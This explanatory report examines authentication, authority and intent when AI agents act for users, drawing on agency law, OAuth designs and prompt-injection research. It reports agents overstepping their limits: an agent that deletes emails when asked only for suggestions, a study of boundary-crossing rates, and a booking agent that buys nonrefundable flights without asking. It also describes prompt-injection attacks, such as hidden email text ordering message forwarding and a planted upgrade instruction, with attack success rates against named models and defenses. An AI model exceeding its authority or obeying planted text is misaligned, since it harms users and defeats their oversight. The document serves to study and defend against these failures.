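# Authentication, authority and intent when AI agents act for users

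## Authentication, authority and intent: three separate questions

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks for a user by taking actions such as browsing a website, sending a message or paying a bill. OpenAI sells AI agents called dots. Its December 2, 2026 announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, describes a typical errand in which a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

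The store that receives such a request has to decide whether to honor it, and if the errand goes wrong, someone has to decide who is responsible. Both decisions depend on three questions. The first, authentication, is who or what sent a message or request. The second, authority, is what the agent may do, where authority means the power to act for someone else with legal effect. The third, intent, is what the person wants done, which can differ from what a password or a particular wording permits.

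A customer who pays by card in a shop usually settles all three questions at once, because they are there in person, own the money and are looking at the goods. When somebody else does the buying, the answer can be yes to one question and no to another.

A thief with a user's stolen password could tell the user's AI agent to send $200 to a new payee. Every permission check would pass because the account is allowed to make transfers of that size, but having the password doesn't prove that the sender is the user.

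An employee logs in properly and asks an AI agent for a colleague's salary record. The request is authentic and her intent is clear, but she has no right to see the record, so she cannot give the agent the right to access it.

A valid payment credential also doesn't show that the user wanted the item at the price paid. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, cite the real case of a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees.

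Conversely, an agent can exceed its authority without doing damage. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) describes a user, Emily, who asks her AI agent which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it also archives several threads and deletes a handful of emails, even though she had asked only for suggestions. The deleted emails are promotions, so Emily loses nothing of value.

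The same researchers measured how often this happens by running AI agents through 286 simulated tasks, each with a defined boundary that the agent could cross but did not need to. The agents crossed it in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In matched pairs of tasks, the rate was similar whether crossing the boundary caused direct harm (17.9%) or not (20.8%), so a test for damage alone would have missed many of the violations. The researchers developed the tasks from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping, so the 19.2% rate reflects behavior in tempting situations and is a poor guide to everyday use.

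Computer security has long treated authentication and authority as separate questions. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for AI agents, states the usual rule that authentication establishes who an entity is and authorization determines what it may do. The question of intent is a more recent addition. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a design for limiting what AI agents can pass on to one another, also checks whether an action is relevant to the task that the user declared at the start.

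Intent is also harder to check than authentication or authority. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) compares checking whether a proposed action would follow the rules with checking whether it would do what the user wanted. A system can predict whether a purchase will stay under budget and later confirm that it did. Nobody can confirm in the same way that the purchase was what the user wanted, because nobody can inspect the user's state of mind. Later feedback is weak evidence, since people judge an instruction partly by how things turned out. The paper concludes that software can only estimate intent and should report the estimate separately from the rule check.

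### Principal, agent and third party

Courts have dealt with delegated acts for centuries without being able to observe intent directly. The rules they developed make up the law of agency, part of the common law, which judges build case by case. *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency* (Kleinberger, 2011) defines agency as a relationship in which, by mutual consent, one person (the agent) undertakes to act on behalf of another (the principal) and subject to the principal's control. For example, when a landowner gives a broker a power of attorney to sell her land, the landowner is the principal, the broker is the agent, and the buyer is a third party, meaning anyone the agent deals with on the principal's behalf. The principal and agent usually need no contract, payment or written document to create the relationship.

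When an AI agent shops for someone, the user is normally the principal and the merchant, bank or website is the third party. The software does the work that a human agent would do, though whether it can be an agent in law is a separate dispute. Unlike the landowner's sale, the purchase also involves a provider, the company that builds or runs the AI agent. Riedl and Desai point out that the provider may have interests of its own in what the agent buys.

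Courts determine what a principal wanted by asking how a reasonable person would have understood the principal's manifestations, the words or conduct by which a person shows assent or a wish to others. Kleinberger illustrates the rule with Henry II of England, who exclaimed in frustration at Archbishop Thomas Becket, "Will nobody rid me of this troublesome cleric?" Four barons heard him and killed Becket. Henry protested that he had never wanted a killing. Kleinberger concludes that the barons were still his agents, because his outburst, reasonably interpreted, showed consent, and his private wish is irrelevant.

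Three doctrines determine whether an agent's act binds the principal. The definitions of the first two come from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of American common law that courts often consult.

- **Actual authority** depends on the agent's belief at the moment of acting. The agent has it if, going by what the principal has manifested to the agent, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants the act done.
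- **Apparent authority** depends on the third party's belief when dealing with the agent. It is a power to bind the principal, and it exists when the third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and can trace that belief to something the principal said or did.
- **Ratification** depends on the principal's choice after the event. A principal who knows the material facts and affirms an unauthorized act gives it the same effect as if the agent had had authority from the start.

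One of Kleinberger's examples, extended slightly, shows all three. An art collector writes to an auction house that a broker will bid for her. She then privately tells the broker to bid no more than $25,000 on any item. Suppose the broker bids $40,000 on one. The broker has no actual authority for that bid and knows it. The bid still binds the collector, because the auction house has her letter and does not know about the limit. If the house had known, the bid would not bind her, but she could still choose to adopt it.

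Some software designers also avoid having to determine what a user privately intended. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) defines intent by the content of a request, not by the user's mental state. It distinguishes the user's stated request, the software's interpretation of it, and the part of that interpretation that existing permissions allow. The interpretation can narrow what the AI agent may do but never widen it. A court would also ask whether the interpretation was reasonable, which this kind of permission check cannot determine. If the software misreads "the 14th" as "the 4th", the check still passes as long as its permissions cover both dates.

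### How an AI agent takes instructions and acts

These agents run on large language models, which take in text and produce text. On its own, a model can write an itinerary but cannot book one. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools and running it in a loop. The model writes the name of a tool and its inputs, such as a flight search with two dates. An ordinary program runs the search and adds the results to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model returns a final answer or reaches a limit.

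The user gives the agent a goal before anyone knows what steps it will take. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records on the user's own system or send them to an outside service. Sending them discloses the records to another company, and permission to process them on the user's system does not cover that. Since the report gets written either way, completing the task does not prove that the agent stayed within its authority.

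Instructions can reach an AI agent through several channels. Users can contact a dot, an OpenAI agent, through ChatGPT, by text message, or in the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams, according to *dots のご紹介* (OpenAI, 2026), the Japanese edition of the launch announcement. Each dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. The agent also reads many things that nobody meant as instructions, including web pages, emails, documents and replies from other companies' software. Conventional programs keep their control logic separate from untrusted data, but an AI agent receives both in the same stream of text.

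That mixture makes prompt injection possible. An attacker plants text in material the agent will read, so that the agent treats it as an instruction. For example, a hotel's web page might contain a sentence telling AI agents to choose the most expensive suite. Zhou and Zhang address this by asking what role a source may play. An agent can get a report recipient's address from a trusted company directory, but the directory entry doesn't authorize it to send that person anything more. Outside material may inform the agent's decision, but reading it gives the agent no new authority.

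To act on the user's accounts, the AI agent also needs a credential, which can be a password, a logged-in browser session, or a token (data that a service accepts in place of a password). The model itself doesn't need access to the credential. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment service, launched on November 13, that lets agents pay without access to the user's actual card details and requires a security check for every purchase.

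Hiding the card number makes theft harder, but the agent can still spend money on the wrong thing. A credential nearly always allows more than the task requires. In Zhou and Zhang's example, access to a document does not necessarily include authority to send it to someone else. Lawyers recognized this problem before AI agents existed. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel, who observed that people who hold power on another's behalf are allowed to use it for fewer purposes than it makes possible.

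### Dana's beach week

An example adapted from *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, Fortune, November 2026) raises all three questions. Dana tells her AI agent to book a beach week within $5,000 and to buy nothing nonrefundable without asking her. The agent buys nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend for $1,900 and books a refundable hotel for $2,400, without asking first. The total is $4,300, and both payments are technically valid.

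In Wagman's version, too, the agent has a $5,000 budget and books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend. It also books a hotel 40 minutes from the beach and accepts a counteroffer from the airline's AI agent that quietly removes the checked bags. Wagman argues that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." Payment systems can verify that a user allowed the spending, but they cannot verify that the agent understood the user's preferences or acted in the user's interest.

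Wagman describes every payment in that story as authorized, as the payments industry would. Agency law would treat Dana's two purchases differently from each other. The flights fit the budget but would fall outside the agent's actual authority, because a human agent with the same instructions could not reasonably believe that Dana wanted a nonrefundable ticket bought without asking her. The hotel would fall within that authority, because it breaks neither of her two limits and she can cancel it. Booking the wrong weekend is also a failure of intent, and would be even if the tickets were refundable.

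ChatGPT Wallet would have given Dana a chance to catch the mistake, because users currently have to approve each purchase. Wagman expects that safeguard to disappear, arguing that an agent that needs approval every time is only a faster checkout button. OpenAI also expects users eventually to delegate purchases within set spending limits, categories or time periods, according to *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026), a Reuters story published by Deccan Chronicle.

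### Two directions of checking

Dana's errand involves two checks by different parties. Her AI agent, or the software around it, checks whether the request it received came from Dana or from someone who picked up her phone, and whether a given sentence is her instruction or text from a hotel's web page. The airline checks whether the agent making a request is acting for Dana and whether she allowed the purchase.

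The AI agent and the airline also have different evidence. The agent has the whole conversation, including the rule about refunds, while the airline has a booking request, a payment credential and perhaps a signed record of what Dana permitted. *AI Identity* describes the Triangle of Trust model, in which each pair among the user, the agent and the service must establish trust separately.

The check by Dana's AI agent and the check by the airline cannot replace each other. If a thief with Dana's phone texts her agent and orders a flight, the agent's check has failed, but the airline's can still pass because the request does come from Dana's agent and the card is hers. If a fraudster runs separate software and tells the airline that it acts for Dana, only the airline can stop the sale, because Dana's own agent never receives a message. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025)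 addresses the second problem with a verifiable chain of authority, which would let third parties confirm automatically that an AI agent has its user's permission.

Dana gave the booking instruction herself, and her own agent made a valid payment to the airline. No theft or fraud was involved. The airline could not see her rule about refunds, which was in the conversation, but the agent could see it and bought the tickets anyway.

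## Checking that an instruction comes from the user

Dana's AI agent receives only text, and the platform that runs it has some evidence of where the text came from. That evidence usually starts with a login, which shows that somebody presented the right password, passkey or one-time code for an account. The account may be weak evidence of who that person is. An email account, for example, proves only that somebody can open the mailbox. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* notes that a service can tie an agent's permission to an email account, a user account at work or a stronger form of digital identity.

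The agent software must be authenticated separately from the person who instructs it, because a real customer can give instructions to a counterfeit agent. South separates the two checks in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation.

### What each kind of evidence proves

Platforms rarely rely on the login alone. They combine it with other evidence, and each kind has its own way of failing.

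| Evidence | What it shows | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Someone presented the account's password, passkey or code | A thief has the password, or a family shares one account |
| Session | The request carries the token that the service issued after login | A thief copies the token, or someone sits down at an open laptop |
| Device | The request comes from a phone or computer that the user registered | Two people share the device, or a thief has it unlocked |
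| Message channel | The message carries the user's phone number, email address or chat name | The sender faked the number, or the user forwarded someone else's words |
| Voice | The sound resembles earlier recordings of the user | Software cloned the voice |
| Fresh confirmation | Someone who can unlock the user's phone or security key approved this act just now | A thief has the phone and its passcode, or the user approves without reading |

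Stolen sessions are a bigger worry with AI agents than with ordinary websites, where someone is usually at the screen and may notice a strange order. An agent can work for hours after the user has gone. South points out that these long tasks can outlast the token the service first issued, so the platform has to renew it. If the platform renews it without a new login, a thief who copied the session on Monday may still have access on Thursday, unless someone revokes it.

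A forwarded message is harder to handle because it passes the technical checks. Suppose Dana forwards an email in which her sister writes, "Book the place on the harbor instead." The email came from Dana's account, but her sister wrote the sentence, and Dana may have meant it as an order or as something to consider. Conventional software avoids this problem by requiring a button click or a completed form, which South describes as a clear grant of intent that an auditor can check later. An AI agent has to work out the instruction from an email thread, or from a scanned invoice with a voice command attached.

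### One login, many authors

Dana logs in once, which authenticates her connection to the platform. The login doesn't show who wrote the web pages, reviews and emails that her agent reads in the same stream of text as her request. A prompt injection is therefore an instruction that reaches the agent during Dana's authenticated session without any check on who wrote it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the example of an attacker who sends an email with hidden text instructing an agent that is summarizing the inbox to forward the last month of internal messages. The attacker doesn't need a password, and can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim.

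Developers label the text a model reads as coming from the user or from a tool, but these labels help less than expected. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how models internally represent the source of a passage and found that the representation depends more on writing style than on the label. When text from a web page sounds like a user, the model represents it as the user's. Before the model produced any output, the degree of this confusion predicted whether an attack would succeed.

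### The confused deputy

Programmers faced a version of this problem decades before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the company gave it permission to write to any file there. The compiler also let customers name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

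Hardy traces the loss to the compiler having authority from two sources, the company and the customer, with no way to keep them apart. No identity check failed, but the compiler used the company's authority to carry out the customer's request. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's own remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and permits its use. A customer would have to supply a capability for the output file, and a customer without access to the billing file could not supply one for it.

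An AI agent puts the user's own access at risk, such as access to her card and inbox, and the person who misuses it may never have logged in to anything. The flaw is also harder to fix than it was in the compiler. The compiler's code handled the statistics file and the debugging file in separate places, so a programmer could attach a different permission to each, but a language model has no such separate places. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'" (a token is a fragment of text).

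SQL injection is an older attack in which a database runs a stranger's data as a command. Programmers can prevent it by sending commands and data separately, but the NCSC doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equally complete fix. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", which means limiting what a confused agent can do as well as trying to prevent the confusion.

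### Ranking, filtering, separating and confirming

Model developers rank instructions by source and train models to follow the ranking. The developer's instructions take priority over the user's, and third-party text should not redirect the agent beyond what the user asked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of automated attempts to redirect it through third-party content, up from 96.23% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This behavior is still learned, and it depends on the model recognizing where a sentence came from, an ability that Ye and colleagues found to be unreliable.

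Filters work from outside the model. In several of its products, Anthropic uses one filter to check incoming material for text that resembles an injected instruction and another to block outgoing actions that look dangerous, so an attack has to get past both.

A stricter approach prevents untrusted data from choosing actions. One such design, CaMeL, plans the steps from the user's request before the agent reads any outside material. A web page can then supply a value, such as a price or a flight number, but cannot add a step. This resembles Hardy's capabilities, because the authority to act comes with the request, so the agent holds no standing authority that outside text could trigger. But many tasks can't be planned in advance, since an agent that finds a flight full, for example, has to decide what to do next from what it has just read.

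The remaining defense is to ask the user again through a channel that the injected text cannot reach. If the agent asks in the chat, the user's answer arrives in the same stream as the injected text, which can falsely state that the user has already agreed. Models vary in how readily they accept such claims. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than its Claude Opus 5.

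South describes a standard called Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, which gets the user's approval outside the conversation with the agent. The agent sends its request to an authorization server, which contacts the user's phone. The user approves or refuses there, and the server sends the decision to the agent. The agent can do other work while it waits, which suits tasks that run while the user is asleep.

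South also describes a proposed addition to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The addition would send the user to a trusted web page in their own browser, so that passwords and payment details never pass through the agent's software.

This kind of confirmation is also better evidence of identity than the original login, because it links a recent unlocking of the phone to one particular action. However, the standard lets the agent attach a message explaining what it wants to do, and an agent misled by a planted instruction may describe the action wrongly. The amount and the item should therefore come from the merchant's order or the payment service.

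### What tests in 2026 found

Anthropic and OpenAI tested their models on nearly the same set of attacks in 2026. Gray Swan, a security testing firm, collected the attacks from public competitions and kept about 1,800, which aimed at harms such as data theft and unauthorized payments. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers had a 1.0% chance of success against Claude Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic, and an 8.5% chance against GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI. The chance was 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, released only months earlier.

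A low success rate can still matter when many agents read the same text. Fable 5.1's rate for a single attempt was 0.1%. If that held on the open web, a planted sentence that 100,000 agents read would redirect about 100 of them.

Those attacks were also fixed in advance, and Anthropic warns that fixed sets can give a false sense of security. Its other tests of Fable 5.1 show how much the result depends on the attacker. The percentages below are shares of all attempts.

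| Setting | Attacker | Success without injection safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing, 110 scenarios | Attacks developed on an older model, 10 tries each | 2.64% | 0% |
| Operating a computer screen, 14 scenarios | Trained on the test scenarios, 200 tries each | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Trained on the test scenarios, 200 tries each | 9.26% | 2.05% |
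| Coding, same 40 scenarios | Stronger version, trained for longer | 56.87% | 12.80% |

Even with safeguards on, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic considers this test far more generous to the attacker than real life, where attackers don't know the exact setup and repeated tries risk detection. Anthropic's cybersecurity filter had sent about 64% of the requests in that test to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through that model, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A user who chooses an agent for its security score may therefore get part of the work from a different model.

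In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the attacker's ability matters. They built 100 scenarios in which the planted goal was usually harmless but unrelated to the user's task, such as recording a blood pressure reading when the task was to book a tutor. A model trained to avoid damage can pass a test full of thefts even if it is bad at telling whose instruction it is following, so harmless goals test that ability more directly.

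An automated attacker had up to 320 tries per scenario. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, tested without its usual surrounding defenses, resisted in 87% of scenarios over the first 150 tries and in 66% over all 320. Three models with downloadable weights, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, resisted in 1%. Against attackers built on weaker Gemini models, Argon had resisted in every scenario over 150 tries. A product could therefore become less secure without changing, as attackers get access to better models.

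Defenses also reduce how much useful work an agent completes, sometimes by a lot. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared several defenses on newly written attacks, which succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defense. CaMeL cut that to 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected text, allowed 7.5% of attacks and kept task completion at 90%. The rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 test cases, so the difference in security between the two may be only two cases, but the difference in task completion is too large to be explained by a few cases.

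Filters can reduce task completion just as much. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates attacks to test defenses, a filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, but generated attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time. With no attack under way, the filter cut the share of tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

Even a failed attack can keep an agent from completing its task. *INFUSE* (2026), which tested mostly smaller models, found that attackers compromised 19.6% of runs on average. They succeeded in only 8.4% of runs against Claude Haiku 4.5, but the model's task completion dropped from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack.

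Asking for confirmation seems to involve a smaller trade-off, though the evidence comes from a different kind of test. OpenAI put its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and measured the harm they caused by mistake. A written policy on when to get the user's approval reduced unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. Some unauthorized transactions remained even with the policy, which is a reason not to rely on the model to ask. A payment service can withhold the money until the user approves, whether or not the model follows the policy.

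The risk also depends on how fully the user specifies the request. On banking tasks in *AutoDojo*, attacks on the undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user had left the choice of action open, and 13.9% when the user had fully specified the request. Dana's request for a week at the beach within $5,000 leaves nearly every choice to the agent.

### The $240 upgrade

Suppose that while Dana's agent is buying the $1,900 flights, it reads an instruction on the airline's booking page for AI agents to add a $240 seat upgrade.

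Most of the checks pass. Dana logged in herself, the session is hers and the request came from her phone. The airline can confirm that it is dealing with her agent, and the card is valid. With the $2,400 hotel, the trip now costs $4,540, still within her budget. But these checks only cover Dana's account and her limits, so they don't establish where the idea of the upgrade came from.

Ranking by source should stop the sentence, because it arrived as web page content and Dana never asked for an upgrade. A filter on incoming text might catch it too. In a design like CaMeL, the sentence would have no effect, because the steps drawn up from Dana's request include buying a flight but not adding extras. However, the same design could also ignore an honest offer. If the page simply listed the upgrade at $240, the agent could reasonably treat that as information and consider whether Dana would like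 more legroom. The agent can't settle that by checking where a sentence came from, because it depends on Dana's intent.

The planted sentence gives the agent no actual authority, because it didn't come from Dana. Whether the agent has apparent authority depends on who planted the sentence. If the airline wrote it, the airline would be relying on its own words as evidence of Dana's wishes. If an advertiser put it on the page without the airline's knowledge, the airline has a better argument, because it saw only an ordinary order from an agent Dana had sent to buy a ticket.

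If the other defenses miss the sentence, a confirmation on Dana's phone is the last chance to catch it before she pays. She doesn't know what the fare was, so she could easily approve a notice that gives only the airline's name and a total of $2,140. If the notice takes its figures from the airline's order and lists the upgrade on a separate line, she can see the $240 charge and refuse it.

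## Setting the limits of what the agent may do

Dana could have ruled out the $240 upgrade by telling her agent what it was allowed to buy before it opened the airline's page. A human assistant would use common sense to fill the gaps in such an instruction, and is expected to under agency law. An airline's computer can only compare a request with a recorded permission, so somebody has to turn Dana's instruction into a permission the computer can check.

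### What an instruction covers

Under sections 2.01 and 3.01 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, actual authority depends on the agent's reasonable understanding of what the principal has said or done. The test applies at the time of each act, so an assistant who had authority to book a hotel on Monday may have lost it by Thursday.

Section 2.02(1) sets out how far the authority extends, and Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) illustrates it. Express authority covers what the principal asked for, such as buying several first-edition gaming books. Implied authority covers what the request takes for granted, such as signing the purchase agreement for those books. The agent may also do whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's goal, so a driver taking a package across the country for someone may buy gasoline on that person's behalf. Many lawyers call this implied authority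 too, but the label doesn't change the outcome because it is actual authority either way.

Incidental authority does not extend to every term in the small print. Suppose the seller of the gaming books includes a clause that sends the buyer's old, unrelated injury claims to private arbitration. An agent told to buy books has no authority to agree to that clause. Open Casebook pairs this example with a 2018 case, *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina*, in which a tax and estate planning lawyer signed an arbitration agreement included in a client's hospital admission form. The court held that the lawyer lacked authority to do so.

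AI agents accept terms and conditions on almost every purchase. By the same reasoning, a human agent in the position of Dana's AI agent could accept the airline's baggage rules, which come with any ticket, but could not waive her rights in an unrelated dispute.

### How OAuth 2.0 records a permission

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for granting an application limited access to an account. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* gives the example of an online calendar that needs to read a user's itinerary from an airline. The process has four steps:

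1. The calendar service sends the user to the airline's authorization server.
2. The user logs in there and sees what the calendar wants to do.
3. If the user approves, the server issues an access token to the calendar.
4. The calendar presents the token with each request, and the airline checks that the token is valid and covers the request.

The calendar never receives the password, and it keeps its access while the user is offline.

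OAuth usually expresses a permission as a scope, often a single word such as "read" or "write". A "write" scope might let Dana's agent book any flight at any price. An extension, Rich Authorization Requests, replaces the single word with structured details. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this extension to carry a rule that lets an agent add something to a shopping cart if the amount is $50 or less. The shop checks each request against the rule.

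A token that names only Dana also makes her agent's actions look like her own. Token exchange, another extension, lets software trade one token for another that identifies the user in one field and the agent acting for that user in a second. If a booking goes wrong, the airline's log then shows that Dana's agent made it.

Dana's rule about nonrefundable purchases needs a further mechanism because it depends on a choice she hasn't made yet. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops many of the internet's technical standards. Its proposal *Txn Challenge* (June 2026) would let a service demand fresh approval for one operation. If the agent picked a nonrefundable fare, the airline would return a challenge, which the agent would take to the authorization server. The server would ask Dana to approve the purchase and, if she agreed, issue a token describing that one purchase.

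### From plain language to rules

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* adapts OAuth and its login extension, OpenID Connect, for AI agents. Its design has three credentials:

- The **user's ID token** comes from a login provider such as Google and identifies the user, as in an everyday login.
- The **agent-ID token** identifies the AI agent and can list what it is able to do.
- The **delegation token** carries the user's own digital signature. It refers to the other two tokens, states what the agent may do, and gives an expiry time or an address where a service can check for revocation.

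The agent-ID token is useful even when nobody disputes the agent's authority. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor's text-only agent logs in to a telemedicine portal that treats the agent as able to do everything a doctor can. The agent produces a diagnosis without viewing a video assessment, and the doctor overlooks the caveat. If the token had listed the agent's limits, the portal could have requested that a human review the video.

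Someone has to write the rules that go into the delegation token. The paper separates limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as which folders the agent may open. It recommends enforcing the resource limits first, because an ordinary program can apply them even after an attacker has tricked the language model.

Few users would write such rules by hand, so a language model writes them from the user's instructions. In the paper's example, a user allows an agent to work in the folders about "projectAlpha" but not in those with financial records. The model lists the project's folders, adds a rule denying access to one called "financials2023", and shows the result to the user, who corrects or approves it.

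The review at the end is the weak point. A user who wants to keep the agent away from all financial records may not notice that the model missed a folder called "Q3 invoices", and a folder that a colleague creates next month won't be on the list. The paper acknowledges that users may miss subtle errors and that longer rules are harder to check. It warns that a prompt injection could lead the model to write rules that are too permissive. It leaves measuring the accuracy of these translations to future work.

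### What a signed approval proves

*Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026), a more recent proposal by engineers at Alibaba and Cisco, makes the bolder claim that its token "cryptographically verifies user intent". The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months unless someone updates it.

In the draft's main example, a user tells an AI agent, "Add something cheap to cart on Nov 11 night." The agent turns this into a structured proposal with a $50 limit and sends it to an authorization server. The server shows the user a sentence about adding items under $50 to the cart during the November 11 promotion, valid until 23:59. When the user clicks to approve, the server signs a record of the displayed text, the click and the time, and puts the record in the token.

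A digital signature shows who signed some data and that nobody has changed it since. In this case the server signs, so the signature is good evidence that someone in the user's session approved that sentence. It can't show that the sentence matches what the user meant by "cheap". The signature would also be valid with either meaning of "night" in the draft's examples, where the approval screen allows purchases until 23:59 but a table defines night as midnight to 6 a.m.

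The user also approves a sentence, while the shop enforces a rule written in code. The draft's sample rule checks only that the transaction is $50 or less. Two $30 items would fit the sentence but fail the rule if the agent added them in one transaction. A $40 purchase would pass the rule, even though the user only asked the agent to put something in the cart. A real system could use a better rule than this sample, but checking the signature wouldn't reveal a mismatch between the sentence and the rule.

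The user's original words would help in a dispute. The draft's audit trail is supposed to record them, but the agent leaves them out of its proposal, and even a reference to them is optional. That reference can be a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, which can confirm that a saved copy is genuine but can't recover the words if nobody saved them.

The draft still improves on letting the agent report that the user agreed. The server displays the request on its own page, so the language model cannot invent the click and the user has a chance to notice a bad translation. *Authorization Evidence and Audit Trail for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu and Parecki, 2026) more accurately describes a similar record as proof of "user confirmation".

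In the 2025 design, the user signs the delegation token herself, so a merchant doesn't have to rely on a server to confirm her approval. But a model may have written the rules she signs, and her signature doesn't ensure that they match her instructions.

Protecting privacy can make the record less useful as evidence. Shops may log the token, so the July framework by Liu and colleagues advises keeping personal details out of the displayed text and using operation identifiers where possible. A record that Dana approved "operation 4471" would be weak evidence of what she thought she was buying.

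### Where the standards stand

The March version of the Agent Operation Authorization draft expired on September 17, 2026. The July framework covers many of the same topics, with companion documents for rules, evidence of consent and delegation chains. It is also an Internet-Draft, due to expire on January 7, 2027.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), raises basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task, and how to revoke its keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing that also mentions a planned demonstration project. In November NIST was still taking comments to help decide the project's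 scope. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, a law firm's summary, describes the proposed demonstration as about agents in enterprise settings, so the project may not directly address a consumer like Dana.

In September, NIST published final guidance on protecting tokens in federal cloud systems, which covers issuing, verifying and revoking them (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). NIST also argues in a blog post that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, tied to their operator's identity, and that existing methods of delegating access can handle many cases.

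The OpenID Foundation, the industry body behind OpenID Connect, is more concerned about the systems organizations have installed. Its March reply to NIST (OpenID Foundation, 2026) describes a gap between the detailed answers that agents expect from identity systems and systems that are "still maturing". A permission as specific as "refundable hotels only" is of little use if the hotel's website supports only "read" and "write".

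### Dana's instruction as permissions

Suppose Dana also asked her agent to find somewhere near the beach that would suit her children, for July 10 to 17, and to book it by Friday. Most of these instructions can become rules that a computer can check, though some rules lose part of what she meant.

| What Dana wants | A rule for it | What the rule can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Spend at most $5,000 | All purchases add up to $5,000 or less | The hotel can't see what the airline charged, so another service has to keep the total |
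| Travel July 10 to 17 | The trip starts and ends on those dates | Very little |
| Flights and a place to stay | The merchant is an airline or a hotel | Airlines also sell seat upgrades and insurance |
| Nothing nonrefundable without asking | The booking is refundable, or Dana has approved it | The merchant may give refunds only as vouchers |
| Book by Friday | The permission expires at midnight on Friday | Very little |
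| Near the beach | The hotel is within one kilometer of the coast | A highway or a cliff may block the way |
| Suitable for her children | The hotel advertises family rooms | Whether her own children would be safe and happy there |

The date rule would have blocked the flights for the wrong weekend, and the refund rule would have made the agent ask first. Both checks are simple, and neither requires the airline to understand Dana's holiday.

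Dana never mentioned a distance, by contrast, so the one-kilometer limit is the model's guess at what "near" means, just as $50 was a guess at "cheap". It would still rule out a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, like the one in Wagman's story, and Dana could change the number if she saw it.

"Suitable for her children" can't be expressed as a number. A hotel with family rooms might have an unfenced pool, which matters if one of the children is three. The agent has to judge suitability from what it knows about the family.

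### A broad token is not broad authority

Suppose the airline offers only one permission, "manage bookings". Dana approves it because her agent can't buy a ticket without it. The token also lets the agent cancel the flight she booked months ago to visit her sister.

If the agent cancels Dana's flight for another trip, the airline's computer will accept the request. A human agent with the same login would have no actual authority to cancel it, because nobody could reasonably think Dana's request for a beach week included canceling another trip. Section 8.09 of the Restatement also requires the agent to act only within actual authority, even if the login allows more.

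The airline might reply that Dana clicked "Allow" under the words "manage bookings". That click is also a manifestation, but under section 2.02(2) manifestations are read in context. An agent that knows about the errand would understand the click as a way to complete the errand. Whether the airline could rely on the click is a question of apparent authority.

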